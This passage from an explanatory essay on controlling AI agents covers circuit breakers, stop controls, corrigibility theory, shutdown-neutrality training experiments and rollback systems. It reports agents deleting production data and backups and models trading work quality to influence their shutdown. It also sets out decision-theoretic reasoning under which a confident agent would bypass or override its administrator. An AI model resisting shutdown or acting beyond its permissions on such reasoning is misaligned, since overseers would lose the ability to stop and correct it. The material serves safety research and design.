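A circuit breaker halts work automatically after repeated errors or refusals. Auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, is one example. If each action has an independent probability $p$ of being blocked, the average number of actions before $k$ blocks in a row is

$$\frac{1-p^k}{(1-p)\,p^k}.$$

Anthropic applied auto mode's classifier to the records of three of the cybersecurity incidents. It would have blocked 66% of the actions in one, 55% in another and 7% in the third. At those rates, an agent would reach three blocks in a row after about 7, 11 and 3,100 actions. The limit of twenty total blocks would be more useful in the third case, because the agent would reach it after about 290 actions. These estimates are rough, since blocks tend to come in clusters and agents change course after them, but they show why a breaker should count total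 failures as well as consecutive ones.

Neither kind of count helps if the harmful actions cause no errors. The September agent deleted files successfully, and the market accepted Knight's orders. In such cases, a breaker has to compare the results with what the job should produce. The SEC suggested that Knight could have compared the orders leaving its system with those entering it. Similarly, if the storage agent deleted more files than the approved plan listed, a harness could halt it.

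Repeated attempts can also multiply before a breaker trips. If an agent, its harness and a tool each try a failing request up to four times, the service may receive it 64 times. Joshi therefore recommends limiting the total number of attempts per episode. After the breaker trips, the job may be half finished. Someone should find the cause before restarting it, because an automatic restart may repeat the fault.

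### Pausing, stopping and killing

Stops are often missing when they are needed. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, agents mostly lacked the technical means for it. The sample probably exaggerates the problem, because incidents stopped early enough to prevent harm may never be recorded.

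*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends controls that operate outside the agent's reasoning, ranging from slowing the agent down to terminating it. These controls matter even more if the agent has a reason to avoid being shut down. The table compares three common controls.

| Control | New calls | Calls already running | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
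| Pause | Wait | Usually continue | The whole run, ready to resume |
| Graceful stop | Only those needed to reach a safe state | Finish or cancel cleanly | Consistent files and a list of unfinished work |
| Hard kill | None | End wherever they are | Whatever had been saved, perhaps incomplete |

Pausing an agent makes sense when a supervisor isn't sure anything is wrong. But a paused agent keeps its credentials, and a long delete command it has already started may keep running in the background. A graceful stop is usually better for ending a job, but it relies on software that may be contributing to the problem. The harness should set a deadline and kill the agent if it hasn't stopped by then.

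A hard kill can do harm of its own, for instance by leaving an archive split between two places if the storage agent was moving it. Let $h$ be the harm per minute if the agent continues, $t$ the minutes a graceful stop would take and $H$ the cost of stopping halfway. Killing the agent is better when

$$ht > H.$$

If an agent moving an archive needs five minutes to stop gracefully, and a half-finished move costs \$3,000 to repair, the harness should kill the agent immediately only if it is doing more than \$600 of harm per minute. Developers can reduce the repair cost by ensuring that a complete copy always exists. The agent could copy the whole archive, check the copy and only then start deleting the originals.

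Sometimes stopping leaves a danger in place. If Knight had disconnected from the market after ten minutes, it would still have held the shares it had bought by mistake, and someone would have had to decide how to sell them.

### The stages of a stop

To stop an agent, the harness should first refuse all new tool calls and requests to the model and withdraw any pending approval requests. In testing, Joshi's own harness met the basic requirement of making no new calls after a stop, but failed the wider check that a stop takes effect everywhere.

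The harness then has to deal with calls already in progress. It can let a short call finish, cancel a call or kill the program running it. Joshi's harness records each action with outside effects before running it, so an investigator can see what might have happened even if no result came back. OpenClaw's FAQ tells users to stop a background program by asking the agent to run a kill command, which is little use if the agent is ignoring instructions.

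Sub-agents may keep running after the main agent stops. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* explains that typing "/stop" in a chat also cancels the sub-agents working for it, but one of the commands available to other software leaves them running. OpenClaw reports how many sub-agents it failed to stop, which is better than just confirming the request. However, if someone kills the main OpenClaw program and restarts it, recently interrupted sub-agents resume automatically, which is convenient after a crash but dangerous after an emergency stop. A stopped agent may also start again overnight if its scheduled jobs aren't cancelled.

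Revoking credentials can stop agents that the harness can't reach. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing agents through private law, points out that revocation doesn't depend wholly on the agent's cooperation and can also invalidate credentials passed on to sub-agents. It gives the example of NVIDIA's OpenShell, which replaces an agent's credentials whenever its sandbox restarts. But a service may still finish work it accepted before the revocation. In an emergency, revocation should come first, whereas in a graceful stop the agent may need its credentials to leave the files in order.

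Someone should copy the logs before deleting the sandbox, because deleting a temporary sandbox often deletes its files too. The logs should include the agent's calls and their results, the settings in use, and the time of each step in stopping the agent. Anthropic could find its incidents months later only because it had kept the records of its test runs.

The last stage is to hand the job to a named person, with a list of what the agent finished, what it left incomplete and what might still be running. That person also needs the authority to decide when the agent may restart. The law offers little guidance on this. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other instruments for governing AI and found that only seven had binding requirements for stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could resume.

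## Whether an agent has reason to accept being shut down

An agent that is good at getting around obstacles may treat a stop control as another obstacle. If the storage agent's goal is to free twenty terabytes and the administrator switches it off after twelve, it frees less than it would have by carrying on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent can therefore have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no survival instinct.

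*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its developers try to correct it, even though most goals give it an incentive to resist. A corrigible agent lets them change it or switch it off and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It also repairs or reports broken safety measures, and any agents it creates are corrigible too. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) similarly describes corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without improperly influencing the overseer.

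Simple software can't consider disabling its own off switch, so the problem arises only with more capable agents. Recent tests suggest that language models comply more often when a shutdown request is clear, but *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) found that some carried on even after verifying that a request was authorised.

### Rewarding an agent for shutting down

One obvious way to give an agent a reason to accept being shut down is to reward it for shutting down. In the model that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent pursues its normal goal unless someone presses a shutdown button, in which case it receives a fixed reward for shutting down.

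Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can give up 1 unit of work to cut that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

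If the reward for being shut down is too low, the agent does best by preventing anyone from pressing the shutdown button, and if it is too high, by getting someone to press it, perhaps by misbehaving. In this example, the agent leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25, and the range shrinks towards exactly 10 as the agent loses less by tampering. The developer would have to match the reward to the value of the agent's remaining work, which keeps changing.

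Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button. The agent would still gain from deceiving its developers, so it would have reason to look for methods the penalties don't cover. They compare such penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts with a different kind of agent, one that aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is.

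Suppose the storage agent is considering whether to delete a folder. Let $U$ be the value of the deletion to the administrator, who knows $U$ while the agent doesn't. The agent has three options. It can bypass the administrator and delete the folder, which is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the deletion and wait. A perfectly rational administrator allows the deletion if $U$ is positive and switches the agent off if it is negative, so deferring is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. This is never less than either alternative:

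$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

Deferring is strictly better whenever the agent thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, because the administrator's response gives it information about $U$. If the administrator moves to shut the agent down, the agent learns that the deletion was a bad idea. The value of information also determined when an agent should ask about unclear instructions.

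For example, suppose $U$ is +10 with 60% probability and −10 with 40% probability. Acting is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$. Deferring is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$.

Now suppose the administrator makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the deletion is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6(1-e)\times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e.$$

If the administrator errs at rate $e$, deferring has an advantage over acting of $4 - 10e$, which falls to zero at $e = 0.4$. Above that rate, the agent does better by bypassing the administrator. Real reviewers may make one kind of error more often than the other. With a reviewer who approves 86.4% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, deferring beats acting only if the reviewer refuses fewer than about 9% of good ones.

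The advantage of deferring also vanishes if the agent is certain of $U$. If it is sure that the deletion is worth +10, acting and deferring to a perfect administrator are both worth 10, and any chance of human error makes acting better. More generally, if the agent believes the deletion is good with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least one half, deferring is worth $10(1-p-e)$ more than acting. The agent should therefore defer only if the administrator is wrong less often than the agent expects to be. By this reasoning, an agent that is 99% confident should override a person who is wrong 2% of the time.

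An agent is sometimes right not to accept being shut down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But whether an agent has reason to accept shutdown is calculated from its own confidence, and the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested were usually overconfident.

People probably make fewer mistakes when the stakes are obvious. To allow for this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the probability $\pi(U)$ that the person permits the action rise with its value. If the agent's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

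$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $\pi'(U)$ is how sharply the person's choice responds to the value of the action and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the agent's best guess. If the person presses the switch at random, the first term is zero and the agent gains nothing by waiting.

An overconfident agent is hard to correct, but making $\sigma$ as large as possible would make the agent less useful. An agent that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants will propose worse actions, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

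### Wrong models and completed learning

Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Human Control*, has objected that the result isn't robust to mistakes in the agent's model of what people want. Suppose the storage agent's developers assumed that administrators care about free space and low bills, and forgot about legal records. Every possibility the agent considers then implies that deleting the tax folder is good. If the administrator tries to shut it down, the agent can only interpret this as human error. Further attempts won't change its conclusion, because it assigns zero probability to the administrator caring about legal records.

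Soares and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which an agent's goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction and it is uncertain only about how to do so. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

Developers can give the agent a broader range of possibilities to consider, but they can't be sure the range includes the truth. Carey suggested looking for designs that depend on fewer things going right, such as an agent that obeys shutdown commands as long as one small, verified component works. A stop control in the harness is based on similar reasoning.

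Another objection is that the agent may lose its reason to defer as it learns. In the game, the agent learns about $U$ only from the person's decision, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is an important limitation. A real agent could also study thousands of the administrator's past decisions. As $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.99, the advantage of deferring to a perfect administrator falls from 4 to 0.1. An agent that had learned all it could about people's wishes would gain nothing by waiting for another decision. It might also disable the switch first, gather the information and then decide for itself.

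Developers want an off switch mainly in case the agent has learned something wrong, so this problem can't be dismissed by saying that an agent that has learned correctly will do what people want anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply more convincingly that knowing what people want is different from knowing the facts. An agent that perfectly understands the administrator's wishes may still not know that tax inspectors are coming on Monday. It is then still uncertain about $U$ and can learn from the administrator's decision. The agent therefore has a reason to defer for as long as people know relevant things that it doesn't. Such cases may become rarer as companies give agents access to more of their records.

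### When interruptions distort learning

The off-switch game is a single decision by an agent that reasons about people. Many agents learn by trial and error, and they could learn to avoid being stopped without reasoning about it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so the robot gets no reward.

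Ignoring later rewards, going outside is worth 1 without interruptions but only 0.5 with them, which is less than sorting is worth. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although its owner still wants the boxes brought in. A robot that could reach its off switch might instead learn to disable it.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution begins by treating an interruption as an action the robot is forced to take, instead of an event in its surroundings. Whether this removes the bias depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

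$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a').$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the weight given to later rewards and $s'$ is the next situation. Q-learning uses the best action available in that situation, whatever the robot does, while Sarsa uses the action $a'$ that the robot takes next, even if that action is forced.

When the robot goes outside and a person stops it, Q-learning still values the trip as if it led to a box worth 1. Sarsa's estimate includes the effect of the shutdown, so it settles near 0.5 and the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that the robot eventually learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Ordinary Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but it can be made so by using the action the robot would have chosen for itself in the learning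 target.

The proofs hold only in the long run, and the agent must keep exploring, so the probability that pressing the button takes effect has to start below 1 and rise towards it during training. This is a drawback in a safety device. The method also assumes that the developer has specified the right rewards. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether policy-search algorithms can easily be made safe in this way, and developers often use such algorithms to train language models.

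An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it also has no reason to prepare for a stop. If the administrator shuts down the storage agent every night at two, the agent should finish moving an archive before then. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

A more capable agent could foresee a shutdown it had never experienced. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems suggesting that such agents, if they meet some innocuous-seeming conditions, will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even to their own detriment. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to do so.

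*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the first theorem. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. If it prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects after one, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause one. The conditions include that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by working backwards from later choices, and is indifferent to tampering with the button in itself.

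A lack of preference between the two outcomes would solve the problem, but in most theories of rational choice, the slightest improvement to either outcome would create a preference, just as it would upset the balance in the table of shutdown rewards. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, notes that people's preferences don't always work this way. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choose at random after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they would always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Such preferences are called incomplete.

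Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences over trajectories, where a trajectory is everything that happens in a run until shutdown. The agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). "Preference" here refers only to behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

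Thornley argues that an agent with no preference about how long it runs before shutdown won't make sacrifices to make one length more likely, and calls this property neutrality. Thornley reasons that a competent agent is never certain when it will be shut down, so each of its options leaves some chance of every length. Resisting shutdown only changes those chances, and usually requires giving up something the agent values. Similarly, someone who likes every flavour equally wouldn't bribe the seller to rig a prize wheel of ice creams. This is Thornley's reply to the objection that such an agent would resist shutdown half the time.

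In Thornley's example, the agent cares only about making paperclips, and resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip.

| Choice | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent that maximises the average number of paperclips it makes will resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at both lengths, so it allows shutdown. The argument works even though the agent's goal is useless to everyone else, so Thornley presents the proposal as a backup in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting.

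The argument has gaps, several of which Thornley discusses. A neutral agent might still resist shutdown when it gives up nothing by doing so. For example, it might build a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because the site was convenient, so Thornley recommends having several ways to shut it down. A neutral agent might also create agents that aren't neutral. Thornley expects most of the agents it creates to be copies that share its neutrality, because making a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require a separate training process.

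Neutral agents can still invest in the future. Suppose one action earns the user \$1 immediately, and another earns \$3 at the next step, but only if the agent is still running. In Thornley's fuller version of neutrality, the agent adds up the results for each possible length of its run and ignores how likely each length is. The quick action scores $1 + 1 = 2$ and the investment scores $0 + 3 = 3$, so the agent invests. But it would also invest if it had a 99% chance of being shut down first, when the investment would earn only three cents on average. Developers could weight the lengths differently in training, but they would have to choose the weights well.

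### Training for neutrality

To train agents this way, developers run the same task many times and reduce the reward each time the agent repeats a run length. The agent can't see its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose the length at random and do the task as well as possible for that length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al., 2025) showed that this worked for simple agents collecting coins in small grid worlds.

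In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to more complex agents and to four language models. The new coin-collecting agents scored about 0.75 in unfamiliar grids on a 0-to-1 scale of how randomly they chose run lengths, while conventionally trained agents scored 0. The new agents also collected a larger share of the coins available in the run length they had chosen, by 11% with one training algorithm and 17% with another.

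The language models chose between written options that each described a shutdown time and a quality of work. After training, their choices scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for randomness, where perfectly random choices would score about 0.90. When the options had the same shutdown time, the models nearly always chose the one with better work.

The researchers then tested whether the models would accept lower scores to influence when they were shut down, a choice that wasn't part of their training. In one test, a model had a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with work scoring 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with work scoring 9. It could cut the chance of an early shutdown to 25%, but its work would then score 1 if shutdown came early and 7 if it came late. This would raise the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent should decline because its work would score lower whether shutdown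 came early or late. A second test used similar choices with smaller gains. The table gives the share of answers in which the models accepted lower scores to influence shutdown.

| Model | Main test, conventional training | Main test, neutrality training | Small gains, conventional training | Small gains, neutrality training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
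| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The training had an effect, but in the main test all four models still made a sacrifice to influence shutdown in about two-thirds of their answers or more, whereas a neutral agent never would. Random guessing alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because the models still chose to influence shutdown in at least 95% of answers when doing so improved the work, and two of them fell below 50% in the second test. Cullen and colleagues had rerun the experiments in October after finding that the order of the options had partly caused some earlier results. The models were small and had no real shutdown to influence, so the results are weak evidence of how a capable agent would act in the middle of a job.

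Thorstad doubts that the theorems show such training to be necessary. The theorems describe an agent that compares running with being shut down, but they leave out what the agent learns when a person asks it to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something it found in the street and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes may object to tampering with the shutdown button after such a request, which violates one of the theorems' conditions. Even without that objection, the agent may take the request as a warning that continuing would do harm, as in the off-switch game.

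Thornley answers that developers may fail to make an agent care about people's wishes in the right way. Thorstad accepts that full alignment is hard, but argues that an imperfectly aligned agent could still care enough about people not to cause a catastrophe after an urgent warning. This is a reasonable reply to the arguments about catastrophe that Thorstad addresses. It is less reassuring for everyday oversight, because an agent could care about the administrator's wishes in general and still resist a stop that it considered a mistake.

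Thorstad also argues that neutrality makes agents less useful. The coin collectors' scores compare their results only with the best possible for the game length they chose. In one of Thorstad's examples, a game lasts two steps, but an agent can extend it by three and collect a second coin. A conventional agent learns to extend it, while a neutral agent does so only half the time. If the extra time gave access to a thousand more coins, the neutral agent would still give them up in half its runs. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, which they plan to test. The loss of usefulness may be acceptable for the storage agent, since the administrator can give it another hour, but it would be greater in jobs where only the agent can tell that more time is needed.

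## Undoing what an agent has done

Stopping an agent doesn't repair the damage it has already done. But if people can easily undo its mistakes, each mistake does less harm, so they can let the agent do more without asking.

Let $L$ be the loss from a harmful action if nobody repairs it, $R$ the cost of restoring what was lost, and $u$ the chance that someone notices in time and the restoration works. The expected loss from a harmful action is then

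$$L' = uR + (1-u)L.$$

In the earlier example of a deletion with a 1% chance of destroying \$1,000 of data, asking the 90% reviewer prevented \$9.00 of harm on average and cost \$2.59. If restoring the folder costs \$5 and works 95% of the time, the expected loss from a wrong deletion, $L'$, is about \$55. Asking then prevents only 49 cents of harm, so the agent should go ahead without asking. This is cheaper than asking as long as restoration works at least 72% of the time. If the folder is worth \$1 million, restoration has to work about 99.97% of the time, and few companies test their backups often enough to know whether theirs does.

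Being able to undo an agent's work also lets people review it afterwards. They can see what the agent changed, instead of guessing from a command what it might change, and they can accept or reject hundreds of changes at once.

### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by what it takes to undo them. The table applies these classes to the storage agent.

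| Class | Example | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | List the files in a folder | Nothing to undo |
| Exactly reversible | Move a folder to a recoverable bin | Move it back |
| Compensable | Buy a year of extra storage | Cancel it and pay a fee |
| Irreversible | Email the payroll file to a stranger | Impossible |

Whether an action can be fully undone depends on the circumstances as well as the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have a complete record of that state, whoever is acting must already have permission to restore it, and outsiders must not have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message that someone has already read therefore doesn't undo posting it, even if the website looks the same as before.

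Reading can also lead to irreversible harm, because an agent that has read a secret may later send it somewhere. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any call that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents can use. About 62% only read data, and they classed 57% of the other 203 as irreversible. Anthropic, by contrast, judged only 0.8% of its customers' tool calls irreversible. The two figures are compatible, since agents may rarely use the riskiest tools, and Waghmare and Sufi rated each tool by the broadest effect it could have. Their ratings are also drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings an AI model had proposed, and the reviewed rating matched the draft for 75 tools and was higher for 67.

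Classifying actions doesn't necessarily reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs without attacks and found that their software would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. Their software did better on attacks, requesting approval for the harmful action in all 29 cases they could trace, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. To reduce the number of requests, a company has to make more of its agent's actions reversible.

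Forbidding every action that can't be undone is too strict for many jobs. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested software that blocks an agent's action unless the software can find steps to reverse it. They tried six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The average score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business, mostly for weaker models, and the two strongest models did worse in five of their six combinations. Many of the blocked actions were presumably what the customer wanted. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the software prevented.

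### What public reports reveal about lost files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study cited earlier on the problems with user review, provides the most detailed evidence on how often people can recover from an agent's mistakes. It covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were issues filed on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and checked its work.

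Most reports had more than one cause, so the counts in the table overlap.

| Source of the problem | Reports | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Deletes the whole project when asked to delete only the files it created |
| Harness | 218 | Blocks a file tool but allows a shell command that does the same thing |
| User | 105 | Turns on automatic approval |

In one case, a user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

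The researchers examined the consequences in 207 reports that described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of them, so a backup of the project alone would often not have been enough. Where the report made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

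These figures can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many sessions the reports came from. They may also exaggerate how often damage is permanent, because someone who loses a year of work is more likely to post about it than someone who restores a file with one command. But they leave out almost all damage that nobody noticed.

### Staging a clean-up

The same researchers built YoloFS, a filesystem that stages an agent's changes, holding them separately until a person accepts them. The September clean-up, in which an agent followed links and deleted working files, shows how this would work.

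When the agent runs its delete command, YoloFS records each deletion in a journal but leaves the original file on the disk. To the agent, the files appear to be gone, so it can continue working normally. After the command, YoloFS takes a snapshot of the files and gives the agent a list of what changed. The list contains about 55,550 deletions, most of them outside the test area.

If the agent recognises the mistake, it can return to the snapshot from before the command, remove the links without following them, and rebuild the test area. The developer then reviews the combined result, which should include only about 7,300 deletions, and commits it. YoloFS changes the original files only after this commit, which the agent can't make itself.

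If the agent doesn't recognise the mistake, the developer can still reject everything. The stored contents of the Git repository, which the real agent deleted along with the files, would also survive, because YoloFS covers the whole disk, not just the project. Staging can't undo reading a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before allowing access to sensitive locations.

The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10. With it, the agent detected and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11. In one of these, a program that was supposed to check code for errors had deleted two source files. In the other three, the agent accepted the damage as a normal part of the job. For example, when a script for publishing software deleted the source folder, the agent treated the deletion as intended.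 YoloFS still held those changes for the user to reject.

These projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easy to spot. The test also didn't have a person review the three remaining cases, and people often miss errors in finished work.

On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it had to wait for the user an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9. That count leaves out the final review, so YoloFS saves the user less time than it appears to. Codex also averaged 0.4 waits per task, by running most commands in its sandbox.

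### Holding messages in an outbox

A filesystem can't stage an email, but a harness can hold it in an outbox until someone has checked the rest of the job. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines filesystem staging with an outbox. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a service failure reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may reveal the key.

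Cordon makes the file changes in a temporary copy, puts the message in the outbox and records which results each later step used. Before committing, it checks the whole job against the user's permissions and the company's rules. If the job passes, Cordon applies the file changes and sends the message. If it fails, Cordon discards both.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden action. An ordinary agent carried out all 45 actions. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 after the fact and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon was designed to handle, so the test provides little evidence of how well it would stop unfamiliar dangers. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

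They also compared ways of undoing five scripted failures, in 15 trials. Cordon's rollback took about 4 milliseconds and left no differences in the files, and the work could resume every time. Because Git doesn't track every file, its ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, and the work could never resume. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 trials but failed to restore changed file permissions.

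### Reversing steps that have already taken effect

Some jobs can't wait for a final commit because each step has to take effect before the next can begin. Database researchers in the 1980s called such a job a saga. Each step has a compensating action, and if the job fails, the system runs these actions in reverse order.

The order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose the storage agent buys a new storage plan, moves the archive there and cancels the old plan. To undo this, it should reinstate the old plan, move the archive back and then cancel the new plan. If it cancelled the new plan first, it might delete the only copy of the archive.

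People can also use this method when they change their minds halfway through a job. Zhai and colleagues roll back only as far as the earliest step that can't be exactly undone and conflicts with the new instructions. In 1,008 simulated runs, this produced results about as good as starting over while wasting about one fifteenth as many completed steps.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lets agents repair cloud services without human approval by making their repairs reversible. One agent detects the failure, another diagnoses it and a third attempts a repair of up to 20 commands. The system rejects commands it can't undo or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

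STRATUS uses alerts, broken service guarantees and failed machines to score how badly a service is doing. In one example, an upgrade raises the score from 15 to 22 while the service is switched off, then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the change. If the new software is faulty, the score rises from 15 to 24 and then 30. A fourth agent then undoes the recorded commands in reverse order until the score returns to 15.

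On two sets of repair tasks, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as the best earlier agents. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the undo agent, although the researchers consider undoing and retrying essential to solving the harder problems. They also prove that a completed or reversed repair never leaves the service with a worse score than it had at the start. The proof assumes that every undo works perfectly and nothing else changes the system during the repair. It also doesn't rule out a worse score while the repair is under way, which could affect customers using the service at that time.

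Before an agent can compensate for an action, it has to know whether the action happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on business tasks in which an action succeeded but the confirmation never arrived. The models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. On the tasks they could normally complete, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. When the agents simply tried again, they duplicated the action in 53% of trials, for instance by charging a customer twice.

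One solution is to give each request a unique key so that the service can ignore repeats. On the two payment tasks, this raised the recovery rates from 40% and 65% to 100% for both. But only three of the twelve services in the test supported such keys, so the agent's developer can't solve the problem alone.

### When a rollback comes too late or goes too far

An outbox or a staged copy works only for actions that pass through it. An agent that uses an unsupported plug-in may change another company's records directly, and restoring the agent's own files won't undo that change. The agent may also repeat a payment afterward, because its restored files no longer show that it has already paid.

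Other people may also have built on the agent's changes. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. Restoring the whole file brought back the original text but erased anything a colleague had added since. Restoring the file only if nobody else had changed it protected colleagues' work, but otherwise left the agent's edit in place. Merging the versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but someone had to resolve any that overlapped. STRATUS avoids such conflicts by allowing only one agent to make changes at a time, which would be impractical on a drive that a whole company uses.

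Late discovery makes both problems worse. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and typically took another 67% of the run to become visible. Restoring the agents' own state to before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the error was in a plan or rule that the agents would have followed again. Someone who restores the files the storage agent deleted should therefore also correct the instruction or assumption that led it to delete them.

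### The PocketOS deletion

Backups may be useless if the agent can delete them too. This seems to have happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a maker of car rental software that was using the agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, the founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had deleted the live database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

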